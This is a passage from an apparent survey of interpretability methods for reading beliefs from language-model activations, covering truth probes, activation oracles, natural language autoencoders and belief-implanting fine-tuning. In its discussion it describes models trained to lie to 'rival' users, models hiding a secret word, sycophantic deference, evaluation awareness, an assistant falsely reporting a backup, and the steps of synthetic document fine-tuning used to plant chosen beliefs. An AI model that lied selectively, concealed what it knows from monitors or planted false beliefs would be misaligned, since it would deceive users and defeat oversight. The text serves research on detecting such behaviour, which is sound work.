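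Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures with two directions instead of one. In their model, the activations for a statement are roughly

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G represents truth in general, while t_P represents truth with its sign reversed for negated statements.

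Subtracting the activations for a false statement from those for a true one gives 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements will therefore tend to learn the direction t_G + t_P. When we apply it to negated statements, the difference between true and false along that direction is

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two have the same length, it can't tell true negated statements from false ones. Training on plain and negated statements together lets us separate the two directions and use only t_G. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built this way distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

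The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured it in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 percent. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and t_G was dominant by the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they nearly always scored the false statement higher, as the formula predicts when t_P is longer. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on negated statements.

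### Finding a direction without labels

Training a probe on labelled statements requires knowing which are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that doesn't need labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, for example by answering "Are cats mammals?" once with "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. It then looks for a linear probe that minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

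[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The part in square brackets is zero when the scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the other part penalises pairs in which neither score is close to 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also showed models a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 82 percent. UnifiedQA seems to have kept information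 about the right answers while copying the pattern of wrong ones.

However, the loss does not refer to truth. Suppose the model represents which statements a certain flat-earther would accept, and he accepts exactly one statement from each pair. A probe that detected this perfectly would have a loss of zero. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point using statements that most Westerners believe and statements that are true in some imaginary world. A probe for falsehood can also have as low a loss as a probe for truth, so Burns and colleagues had to choose which end of the scale meant "true". For simplicity, they used whichever gave the higher accuracy. Subtracting the averages removes the most obvious difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most obvious difference may not be what the model knows.

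### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that neither accuracy nor consistency is enough to identify a belief. A state can meet each of their four standards to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly marks true statements as true where we expect the model to know the answer | Score the probe on settled facts, such as which country a city is in |
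| Coherence | The marks are logically consistent and survive rewording | Compare the scores for "Paris is in France", its negation, and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works on different subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on plants |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Alter the activations so that a true statement is marked false, and check whether the model does worse |

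Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. But we can test a probe's accuracy only where we already know the answer. We can't test it on whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, though we might most want to know a model's view on questions of that sort.

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score because they describe the same state of affairs. On some views of content, Anna's sentences about the morning star and the evening star also describe the same state of affairs, but a probe that gave them different scores would be describing her beliefs correctly. When we attribute fine-grained beliefs, we should therefore expect equal scores only if the model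 is in a position to know that the two sentences are equivalent.

To illustrate how we could test whether a model uses a piece of information, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. Suppose we shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that information. This is better evidence of belief than a change in its answer to "true or false?", because a belief should affect decisions as well as reports.

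Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2 13B whether the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false, and replaced some of the model's activations with those from the same sentence with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence made the model more inclined to answer "TRUE". They also changed the model's answers by shifting activations along the truth direction.

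Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They used linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on individual attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports use. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for individual heads especially encouraging, and they argue that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts.

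A state should meet all four standards at once, which other work suggests is harder. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions that distinguished true from false on many subjects and others that worked on only one. They shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along each kind of direction while it answered factual questions. Most of the narrow directions increased its preference for correct answers, while the general direction reduced it. The general direction therefore did badly on use, despite doing best on uniformity. The effects were small, though, and the general direction also covered cases where a model gives in to a user, which may have made it less suited to factual questions.

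### How far truth probes generalise

Probes can now tell true from false fairly easily for simple statements of fact. *Social Priors* (2026) tested one truth direction from Qwen3-32B, without adjustment, in 15 versions of the model with further training. On 200 new statements, its score for ranking true statements above false ones was between 0.94 and 1.00. But a good ranking doesn't make the probe reliable on a single statement. When the threshold let only 1 percent of false statements pass as true, the probe typically identified only half of the true ones.

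Probes do less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the same statements. The activations therefore held some information about whether the longer statements were true, which the probe trained on shorter lists failed to detect. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer such questions, so the probes may have done less well partly because these fairly small models often couldn't answer them.

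Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. With questions like this, probes trained on one-step sums perfectly distinguished true from false statements about cities. A model may not judge a statement in the same way when it isn't asked for a verdict.

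Probing models' own answers is harder still, because a probe trained to recognise correct answers might learn, for example, that they tend to be short. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not use an answer's length alone to tell whether the word was right.

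Bhandari and colleagues trained these probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three small models. The probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may account for some of the improvement. These scores are well above chance but too low to show what a model believes about a particular answer.

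### What a probe may track instead of truth

A probe can learn any property that separates the statements labelled true from those labelled false. To find out which one it has learned, we need to test it on statements that have some of these properties but not others.

A probe trained to detect truth might instead track how likely a statement is to appear in text. For plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability LLaMA-2 70B assigned to the statement. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rated "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked probability would therefore tend to misclassify negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also made a set of 10,000 texts that were neither true nor false, each ending in either a very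 likely word or a much less likely one. Training a probe on these texts gives a direction for probability that researchers can compare with the truth direction.

Separating truth from what people believe is harder. Researchers need uncontroversial statements for training, and nearly all of these are both true and widely accepted. Friedman and Duede (2026) mention in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the same labels may also fit other properties, such as being reasonable, common knowledge or widely believed by experts. They also doubt that probes are fine-grained enough to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes.

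Testing a probe on common misconceptions, such as the one about using ten per cent of our brains, can help show whether it tracks truth or popular opinion, but not whether it tracks truth or expert opinion. For that, we could use a fact found only in the conversation, such as that the library shut at noon today for repairs, since experts would have no view about it. But a high score might then show only that the text contains the statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that probes' outputs depend on related sentences that come before the statement. We would expect this if a probe detected a belief that responds to evidence, but also if it tracked what the text supports.

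We could instead have the model infer the fact. For example, we could tell it that the library shuts at noon whenever the boiler breaks, and that the boiler broke this morning. "The library shut at noon" would then be true without appearing in the text.

Another possibility is that probes detect correctness in a broader sense. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of statement, including facts, definitions and events in fiction, and found that probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. A probe trained on ordinary facts would therefore tend to give "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" a high score. The model presumably doesn't believe that Frodo existed. If it believes anything here, it believes that this happens in *The Lord of the Rings*, which the sentence doesn't mention. The probes also worked on descriptions of behaviour labelled as ethical or unethical, such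 as "I told the jury the correct information". This suggests that they detect something closer to "this is the right thing to say or do" than to "this is so".

### Truth or what this speaker would say

A probe may also track the answer that the situation calls for. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt gave a model the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and a user asked for it. Training rewarded the model for telling the truth to users who called themselves allies and lying to users who called themselves rivals. One model, Gemma 2 9B, learned to lie to rivals every time.

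A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 when Jayabahu tested it on conversations with rivals, so it got the flag's value backwards almost every time. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored a perfect 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied.

The flag's value and the answer the model should give are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore have learned to detect either one, and its score of 0.006 for detecting the value with rivals is the same as a score of 0.994 for detecting the required answer. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, which may have helped it, but its success shows that the activations still contained information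 about the flag's value.

In another model, Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate in conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. So even if a probe is perfectly accurate in honest conversations, we can't infer what it will detect when the model lies. Even the better probes may have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt. When Jayabahu had models infer the value instead, none of them lied reliably enough for a proper test.

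Probe results are harder to interpret when the model might actually have changed its mind. Ying and colleagues collected cases where Llama 3.3 70B dropped its original answer to a science question after a user claimed expertise and gave a different answer. Probes trained on the other kinds of statement could barely distinguish these cases from cases where the model kept its answer, scoring about 0.55. The probes may have missed a lie, or the model may have taken the user's claimed PhD as a good reason to change its view. Probes trained on such cases could recognise them, but might have been detecting deference to the user.

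In another of their tests, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the labels counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expected should have scored close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they did not consistently track either.

*Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged as the user replied over several turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept. The model's belief may have changed, and its answer as a result, or the probe may only have detected which answer the model was going to give. To test this, we could instruct the model to repeat a particular answer whatever it thinks, then give it strong evidence that the answer is wrong. The probe's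 reading should change if it tracks belief, but not if it only tracks the coming answer.

### The researcher chooses the sentence

Even a perfect truth probe would only show whether a model takes the sentences we give it to be true, so it could miss beliefs we didn't think to test. Suppose an assistant wrote "I have backed up your files" and we want to know whether it was lying. We could probe its activations as it reads "the backup command ran" and "the files are safe". A high score for the first and a low score for the second would suggest that it claimed more than it believed. But if the assistant mistakenly thought the user wanted only one folder backed up, neither score would reveal that.

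Another problem is that a model may regard several close contents as true. If a library's website lists its hours correctly, "the library closes at six" and "the website says the library closes at six" should both get high scores. If we then tell the model, as in the earlier follow-up questions, that the library is closing early today without updating its website, the score for "the library closes at six today" should fall, while the score for the sentence about the website should not. This would show that the model can distinguish the two contents, but not which of them led it to write "the library closes at six".

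Giving a model a sentence to test, like asking it a follow-up question, may create a view that the model didn't have before. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that asking for a verdict changes the state that a probe measures, and presenting the sentence without asking for a verdict might change it too. A high score for "the files are safe" might therefore reflect a judgement that the model made only when we gave it those words. To find out what the model had in mind when it wrote to the user, we would need to decode the content from its activations at that moment.

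## Evidence from activations about the content itself

A truth probe can score "the files are safe" only after a researcher has thought of that sentence. Chalmers has a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought log would be a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and intends, worked out from its computation and any relevant facts about its surroundings. His sample log for a system playing chess amounts to this:

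| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win the game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | The queen goes to f8 |

Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability, which means explaining what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. If the assistant wrote "I have backed up your files", a log of its attitudes would show whether it had judged that the files were safe or only that the command had run.

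A complete log is probably impossible, because there could be endless tacit beliefs, such as that there are fewer than twenty planets. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. Some contents may also be impossible to express exactly in English. Beck thinks this is true of animals' thoughts, and Chalmers accepts that a log might need new notation for such contents. No current method can produce such a log, but several can produce parts of one.

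### Information and use

To fill in the "content" column, we need a way to tell what a model's activations represent. Most philosophical theories of mental content rely on one or both of two principles.

According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle is in view, so they represent edges at that angle. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it causes. If strengthening a pattern of activations makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

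Suppose a pattern appears in our assistant's activations whenever a backup command finishes without an error. The files are nearly always safe then, so the pattern correlates about equally well with "the command ran" and "the files are safe". Testing how the assistant uses the pattern could distinguish the two. If strengthening the pattern makes the assistant delete the originals without checking the copies, the assistant is treating it as information about the files. If it only makes the assistant report that the command has finished, "the command ran" fits better.

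Chalmers notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, for which use works better. The most convincing experiments on language models combine information and use.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Causal tracing relies almost entirely on how a model uses its activations. In a 2022 experiment that Chalmers describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer produced "Paris". Then they restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time to see which parts brought "Paris" back. Apart from the activations just before the output, those in a certain middle layer mattered most.

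Researchers can use this result to edit the fact by adjusting the middle layer until the model tends to produce "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model's outputs place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and also include advice to fly to Rome to see it. The advice suggests that the edit changed more than the ending of one sentence.

But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". As with the reversal curse, it may have stored the fact in a form it could retrieve when prompted with the Eiffel Tower but not when prompted with Rome. Edits can also depend on particular words, since the model seems to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

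The flight advice doesn't show whether the model now believes that the tower stands in Rome or has only linked the tower with Rome as a destination. To find out, we could ask the model what a visitor would see from the top. A model that believed the tower was in Rome should describe St Peter's Basilica, while one with only the link might still describe the Seine. Even then, researchers would have to pick the fact before using causal tracing, so they can use it to check an entry in a thought log but not to find new ones.

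### Black discs or my discs

Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes on the network's activations to identify the state of each square, such as whether e4 held a black disc, and the probes were highly accurate.

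The researchers also changed the activations so that a probe would read "white disc on e4" instead of "black disc on e4". The network then produced moves that fit a white disc there. This is better evidence of content than a probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the activations carry the information and that the network uses it.

The exact content still depends on how researchers describe the board. Friedman and Duede point out that labelling the discs "black" and "white" gives very different results from labelling them "mine" and "yours". If e4 holds a black disc, "there is a black disc on e4" and "there is one of my discs on e4" are both true on Black's turn, but only the first is true on White's turn. Researchers who looked only at positions where it was Black's turn could not tell these contents apart. Testing the same disc on successive turns would separate them if the disc hadn't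 changed colour, because a state that represents "black" should stay the same while a state that represents "mine" should change.

### Whether Greg and Italy belong together

An Othello probe decodes one statement that its designers chose. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead built statements out of parts. If a model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru," one probe detects the names Greg and Laura in the activations, and another detects the countries Italy and Peru. The method then has to determine which person lives in which country.

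It does this with a part of the activations called the binding subspace, where words that belong together have similar values. Roughly, the activations for the four words are

Greg: f(Greg) + b₁, Italy: f(Italy) + b₁

Laura: f(Laura) + b₂, Peru: f(Peru) + b₂

Here f is the part that carries the word's meaning, and b₁ and b₂ act as tags. Greg and Italy share a tag, so the method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple English sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Their outputs matched the text in some cases where the model's answers did not, such as when an attacker had hidden instructions in the prompt or the model answered from gender stereotypes.

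In a draft called *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, the philosopher Anna Tsvetkov objects that none of this shows that a network represents propositions. A probe may take separate concepts from different parts of the network and combine them itself. An Othello network might represent squares and colours separately and connect them through many small rules about what happens after particular moves. Changing its activations would still change its moves, so interventions can't rule this out. Tsvetkov compares the tags in Feng and colleagues' work to putting the same folder label on two files, which doesn't merge them into one. On this view, a proposition requires a single structure that contains all its parts.

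That requirement seems too strong for our purposes. The concepts alone would be the same whether Greg lived in Italy and Laura in Peru or the other way round, but the tags would differ. If the model uses the tags to answer questions, it can distinguish the two situations without storing either as a single unit. A written sentence is also made of separate words, tied together by their order.

Tsvetkov's more serious point is that no part of the tagged activations stands for "lives in". The tags show that Greg is paired with Italy, but the researchers supply "LivesIn". The same pairing would fit "Greg was born in Italy" and "Greg is on holiday in Italy". Researchers could give the model a text in which Greg was born in Italy but lives in Peru, and check whether the activations link him to the two countries differently.

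### Sparse autoencoders and their concepts

All these methods look for contents that researchers have chosen, but a sparse autoencoder can also find contents they haven't. It is a small network that learns to reproduce a model's activations after passing them through a middle layer in which very few units are active at once. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time.

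Researchers then work out what each unit stands for, mainly by reading the passages that activate it. They could interpret just under half of the units in Claude 3 Sonnet, partly with Claude's help. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and strengthening the unit made the bridge come up again and again in the model's output. Others seemed to stand for Rwanda, neuroscience or sadness.

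A unit's label can be more specific than what activates the unit. Other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge unit, so "famous bridge" might describe it better in some contexts. Another unit was active when the model flattered people, but a model can flatter someone without having any concept of flattery. A missing unit is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. The study found units for only just over half of London's boroughs, but a larger autoencoder might have found more.

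Chalmers thinks that sparse autoencoders could log active concepts, though not yet whole propositions. For our assistant, such a log might list *backup*, *files* and *success*, which would fit "the backup succeeded", "the backup has not succeeded" and "the user wants to know whether the backup succeeded". Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with something like Feng and colleagues' tags to find out which concepts go together.

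### Asking a second model what the activations mean

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced a version of this called LatentQA, in which a model receives activations and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the training to many more kinds of question.

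An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" As the oracle processes the prompt, software adds activations from the model under study at the placeholders. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that required predicting the words just before or after the activations.

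The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. The oracle answered about 14 percent of questions correctly for open-weight models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without the training, the figure for the open-weight models was about 5 percent.

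The oracles often guessed wrong, and they had not been trained to say when they were unsure. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that asking repeatedly helps. A single answer to the secret-word question was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they took ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases met that threshold.

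It is easy to check whether an oracle has named a secret word correctly, but harder to check what it says about most beliefs. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the oracles' free-text answers to safety questions were too generic to check. Researchers can force a definite answer by offering a choice. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", and put the options in both orders in case the oracle favoured the last one. But if the model had only noticed that the prompt looked artificial, neither option would have been correct.

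### Descriptions that have to reproduce the activations

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder, a method from Anthropic researchers that doesn't need such questions. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reproduce the activation's numbers from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original numbers h and the reconstruction ĥ.

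The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstruction has an error of 0.3 and guessing the average has an error of 1, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

The researchers repeated the earlier "grab it" rhyming experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the new line. They changed "rabbit" and related words such as "carrot" in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activations. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

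The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description might name a king who doesn't appear in the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more details that the text did not support. Chen reduced this increase by training the describer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than on one best guess.

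Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* why a false description can score well. The description only has to let the reconstructor identify the right activation, and it can do that without being true. If the describer always names a certain king when a text is about his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat his name as a sign of the dynasty.

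Šekrst and Geld apply the same criticism to descriptions that say a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had checked that such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt is artificial" would change in the same way. We could distinguish that state from a belief about being tested by using artificial-looking prompts from real users and tests that closely copy ordinary work. A state that represents artificiality should respond to the artificial-looking prompts even if the model has good evidence that nobody is testing it.

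### Whose words the description uses

The describing model has its own knowledge and habits, so the precise wording of a description might come from it and not from the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in several ways.

The first test used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as what currency a country uses. A LatentQA describer got 64 percent right from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, but the same model also got 64 percent right when it read the original text and the question. The describer might therefore have worked out from the activations which country the text mentioned, then supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

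Li and colleagues then trained the model under study on facts that the describer hadn't been trained on. When these were about imaginary people with made-up countries, foods and games, the describer got none right. When the foods and countries were real but shuffled so that they didn't match people's names, its answers fitted the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones. Its answers seemed to be based on the names, as when someone guesses that Maria Silva comes from Brazil. In a further test, they trained only the describer on the facts. It then gave answers that could not have come from the model under study.

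Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on shuffled facts, although they hadn't learned the facts either, so some of their correct answers probably came from the activations. The difference may come from the oracles' more varied training or from how well the models had learned the facts. Karvonen and colleagues' models could answer over 80 percent of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

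Single words in a description can also come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined activations for words in an analogy to make a vector for the missing word. Given "Paris", "France" and "Tokyo", for example, the missing word would be "Japan". Where the signal was strongest, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions included the missing word. They did not produce it by first mentioning one of the other words and then moving to a related one.

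That result supports individual concepts but not whole sentences. To test a sentence, we could give the same describer activations from two slightly different contents. One copy of the assistant might read a log showing that the backup command had run, and another a log showing that someone had also checked the backed-up files. If the describer wrote "the files are safe" for both, we would have no reason to attribute that exact belief to the first copy. We could also give the same activations to describers with different training and distrust any detail that differed between their descriptions.

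The reconstructor can also recover details through a private code it has developed with the describer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore also scores descriptions with a reconstructor that did not train alongside the describer, and checks the faithfulness of each claim separately. Separate checks matter for beliefs because a description may get the king's dynasty right but his name wrong.

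A describer can leave things out as well. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. If an oracle doesn't mention a failed backup, we can't conclude that the assistant was unaware of it.

### A stored colour that belongs to nobody

Even a perfect description of content would not show that a model believes it. A model that reads a story has to represent both what the characters believe and what is true in the story. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied how models distinguish the two, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." When asked to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is", capable models usually gave the right colour for each.

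The researchers looked for a small part of the activations that controlled the colour in the answer. They tested each candidate by replacing it with the same part of the activations from a text about a different colour, then checking whether the answer changed to match. The part that controlled answers about Anna also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect in three families of models. It acts as a label for a colour, such as blue, that doesn't indicate whether blue is the real colour or the one Anna has in mind.

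A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, selected which colour the model gave. The researchers took this part from a text about someone's belief about another object in another colour, and inserted it into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which models usually completed with the real colour. The models switched to the colour Anna believed the cup was, and never gave the colour from the other text. OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on questions about Anna fell from about 96 percent to zero when the researchers removed the part that selected beliefs.

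In one model, a probe classified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The information was present at that word, but the part that controlled which colour the model answered didn't contain it. A researcher who relied only on the probe would have located the distinction in the wrong place.

A tool that read only the stored colour might report "the cup is blue" and lead us to attribute that belief to the model, when the model was only tracking Anna's belief. Reading the selecting part as well would correct this mistake but still wouldn't show what the model itself believes. "Reality" here means what is true in the story, and a model can follow a story without believing that the cup exists. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states count as beliefs.

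### Whether the strongest concept guides the answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs by their effect on what models do. They gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with a false answer attributed to some source. For example, they might tell a model that the BBC calls New York the capital of France, then ask it what the capital is. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers measured how strongly *Paris* and *New York* appeared in the models' activations.

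To do this, they took the activations from each layer at each step of the reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of a word that the model had to describe. If the description mentioned Paris, *Paris* scored 1 for that layer and step, and otherwise it scored 0. They call the average the belief dominance of *Paris*:

BD = (1/(n·L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψᵢₗ

Here n is the number of steps, L is the number of layers, and ψᵢₗ is the score at step i and layer l. With 50 steps and 80 layers, there are 4,000 step-layer pairs. If the score is 1 at 1,200 of these pairs for *Paris* and at 800 for *New York*, their dominance is 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

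The researchers varied how reliable the source of a false claim seemed, and whether they instructed the model to trust the user or its own knowledge. These changes shifted the balance between the two concepts, and the balance predicted the model's final answer. Strengthening one of the concepts changed the answer 66.7 to 85.4 percent of the time. The measured activations therefore help cause the answer, as the use principle requires.

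But they call a concept such as *Paris* a belief, and that concept could correspond to several propositions. The model may believe that Paris is the capital of France, or only that "Paris" is the answer it should give. The answer it should give can differ from what it believes about the capital when the instructions say to treat the user's claims as authoritative. *New York* could then become dominant because the model is preparing to say it, even if the model still believes that Paris is the capital.

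It would help to separate these possibilities with a question whose answer depends on the capital but which doesn't ask for its name. After strengthening *New York*, researchers could ask the model whether someone can travel from London to the French capital by train. If it answered that the Atlantic makes this impossible, the intervention would have changed its belief about where the capital is. If it recommended the Eurostar, the intervention would probably have changed only the name it gave.

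## Behaviour and internals compared where the intended belief is known

If an assistant writes "I have backed up your files" but a truth probe gives "the files are safe" a low score, the assistant may have lied or the probe may be wrong. To find out how often each kind of evidence is misleading, we would need to compare both with a record of what the assistant believed, and no such record exists for an ordinary model.

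Researchers usually train and test probes with labels that don't independently show what the model believes. Some labels mark which statements are true, so the researchers have to assume that the model agrees with them. Others come from the model's own answers, so a good probe will match those answers even when they are lies. Smith and colleagues point out that asking a model about something in several wordings is often enough to establish what it believes. But it may not be enough when the model is keeping up a lie, which is when a second method would be most useful.

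Clayton and Dickinson had a similar problem with scrub jays, and they dealt with it by controlling what each bird learned about whether worms rot. Researchers can similarly train a language model to believe a claim they have chosen. They then know which belief to look for and can compare the model with a copy that didn't receive this training. But they still don't know whether the model holds the belief they intended. As Smith and colleagues say, checking that the training worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief.

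### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

The main technique for implanting a belief is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which the persona experiment on Qwen3-32B also used. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carried it out in four steps:

1. They started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences.
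2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each kind, and wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They trained the model to predict the next token throughout this mixture, as in pre-training, but not to predict the tag itself.

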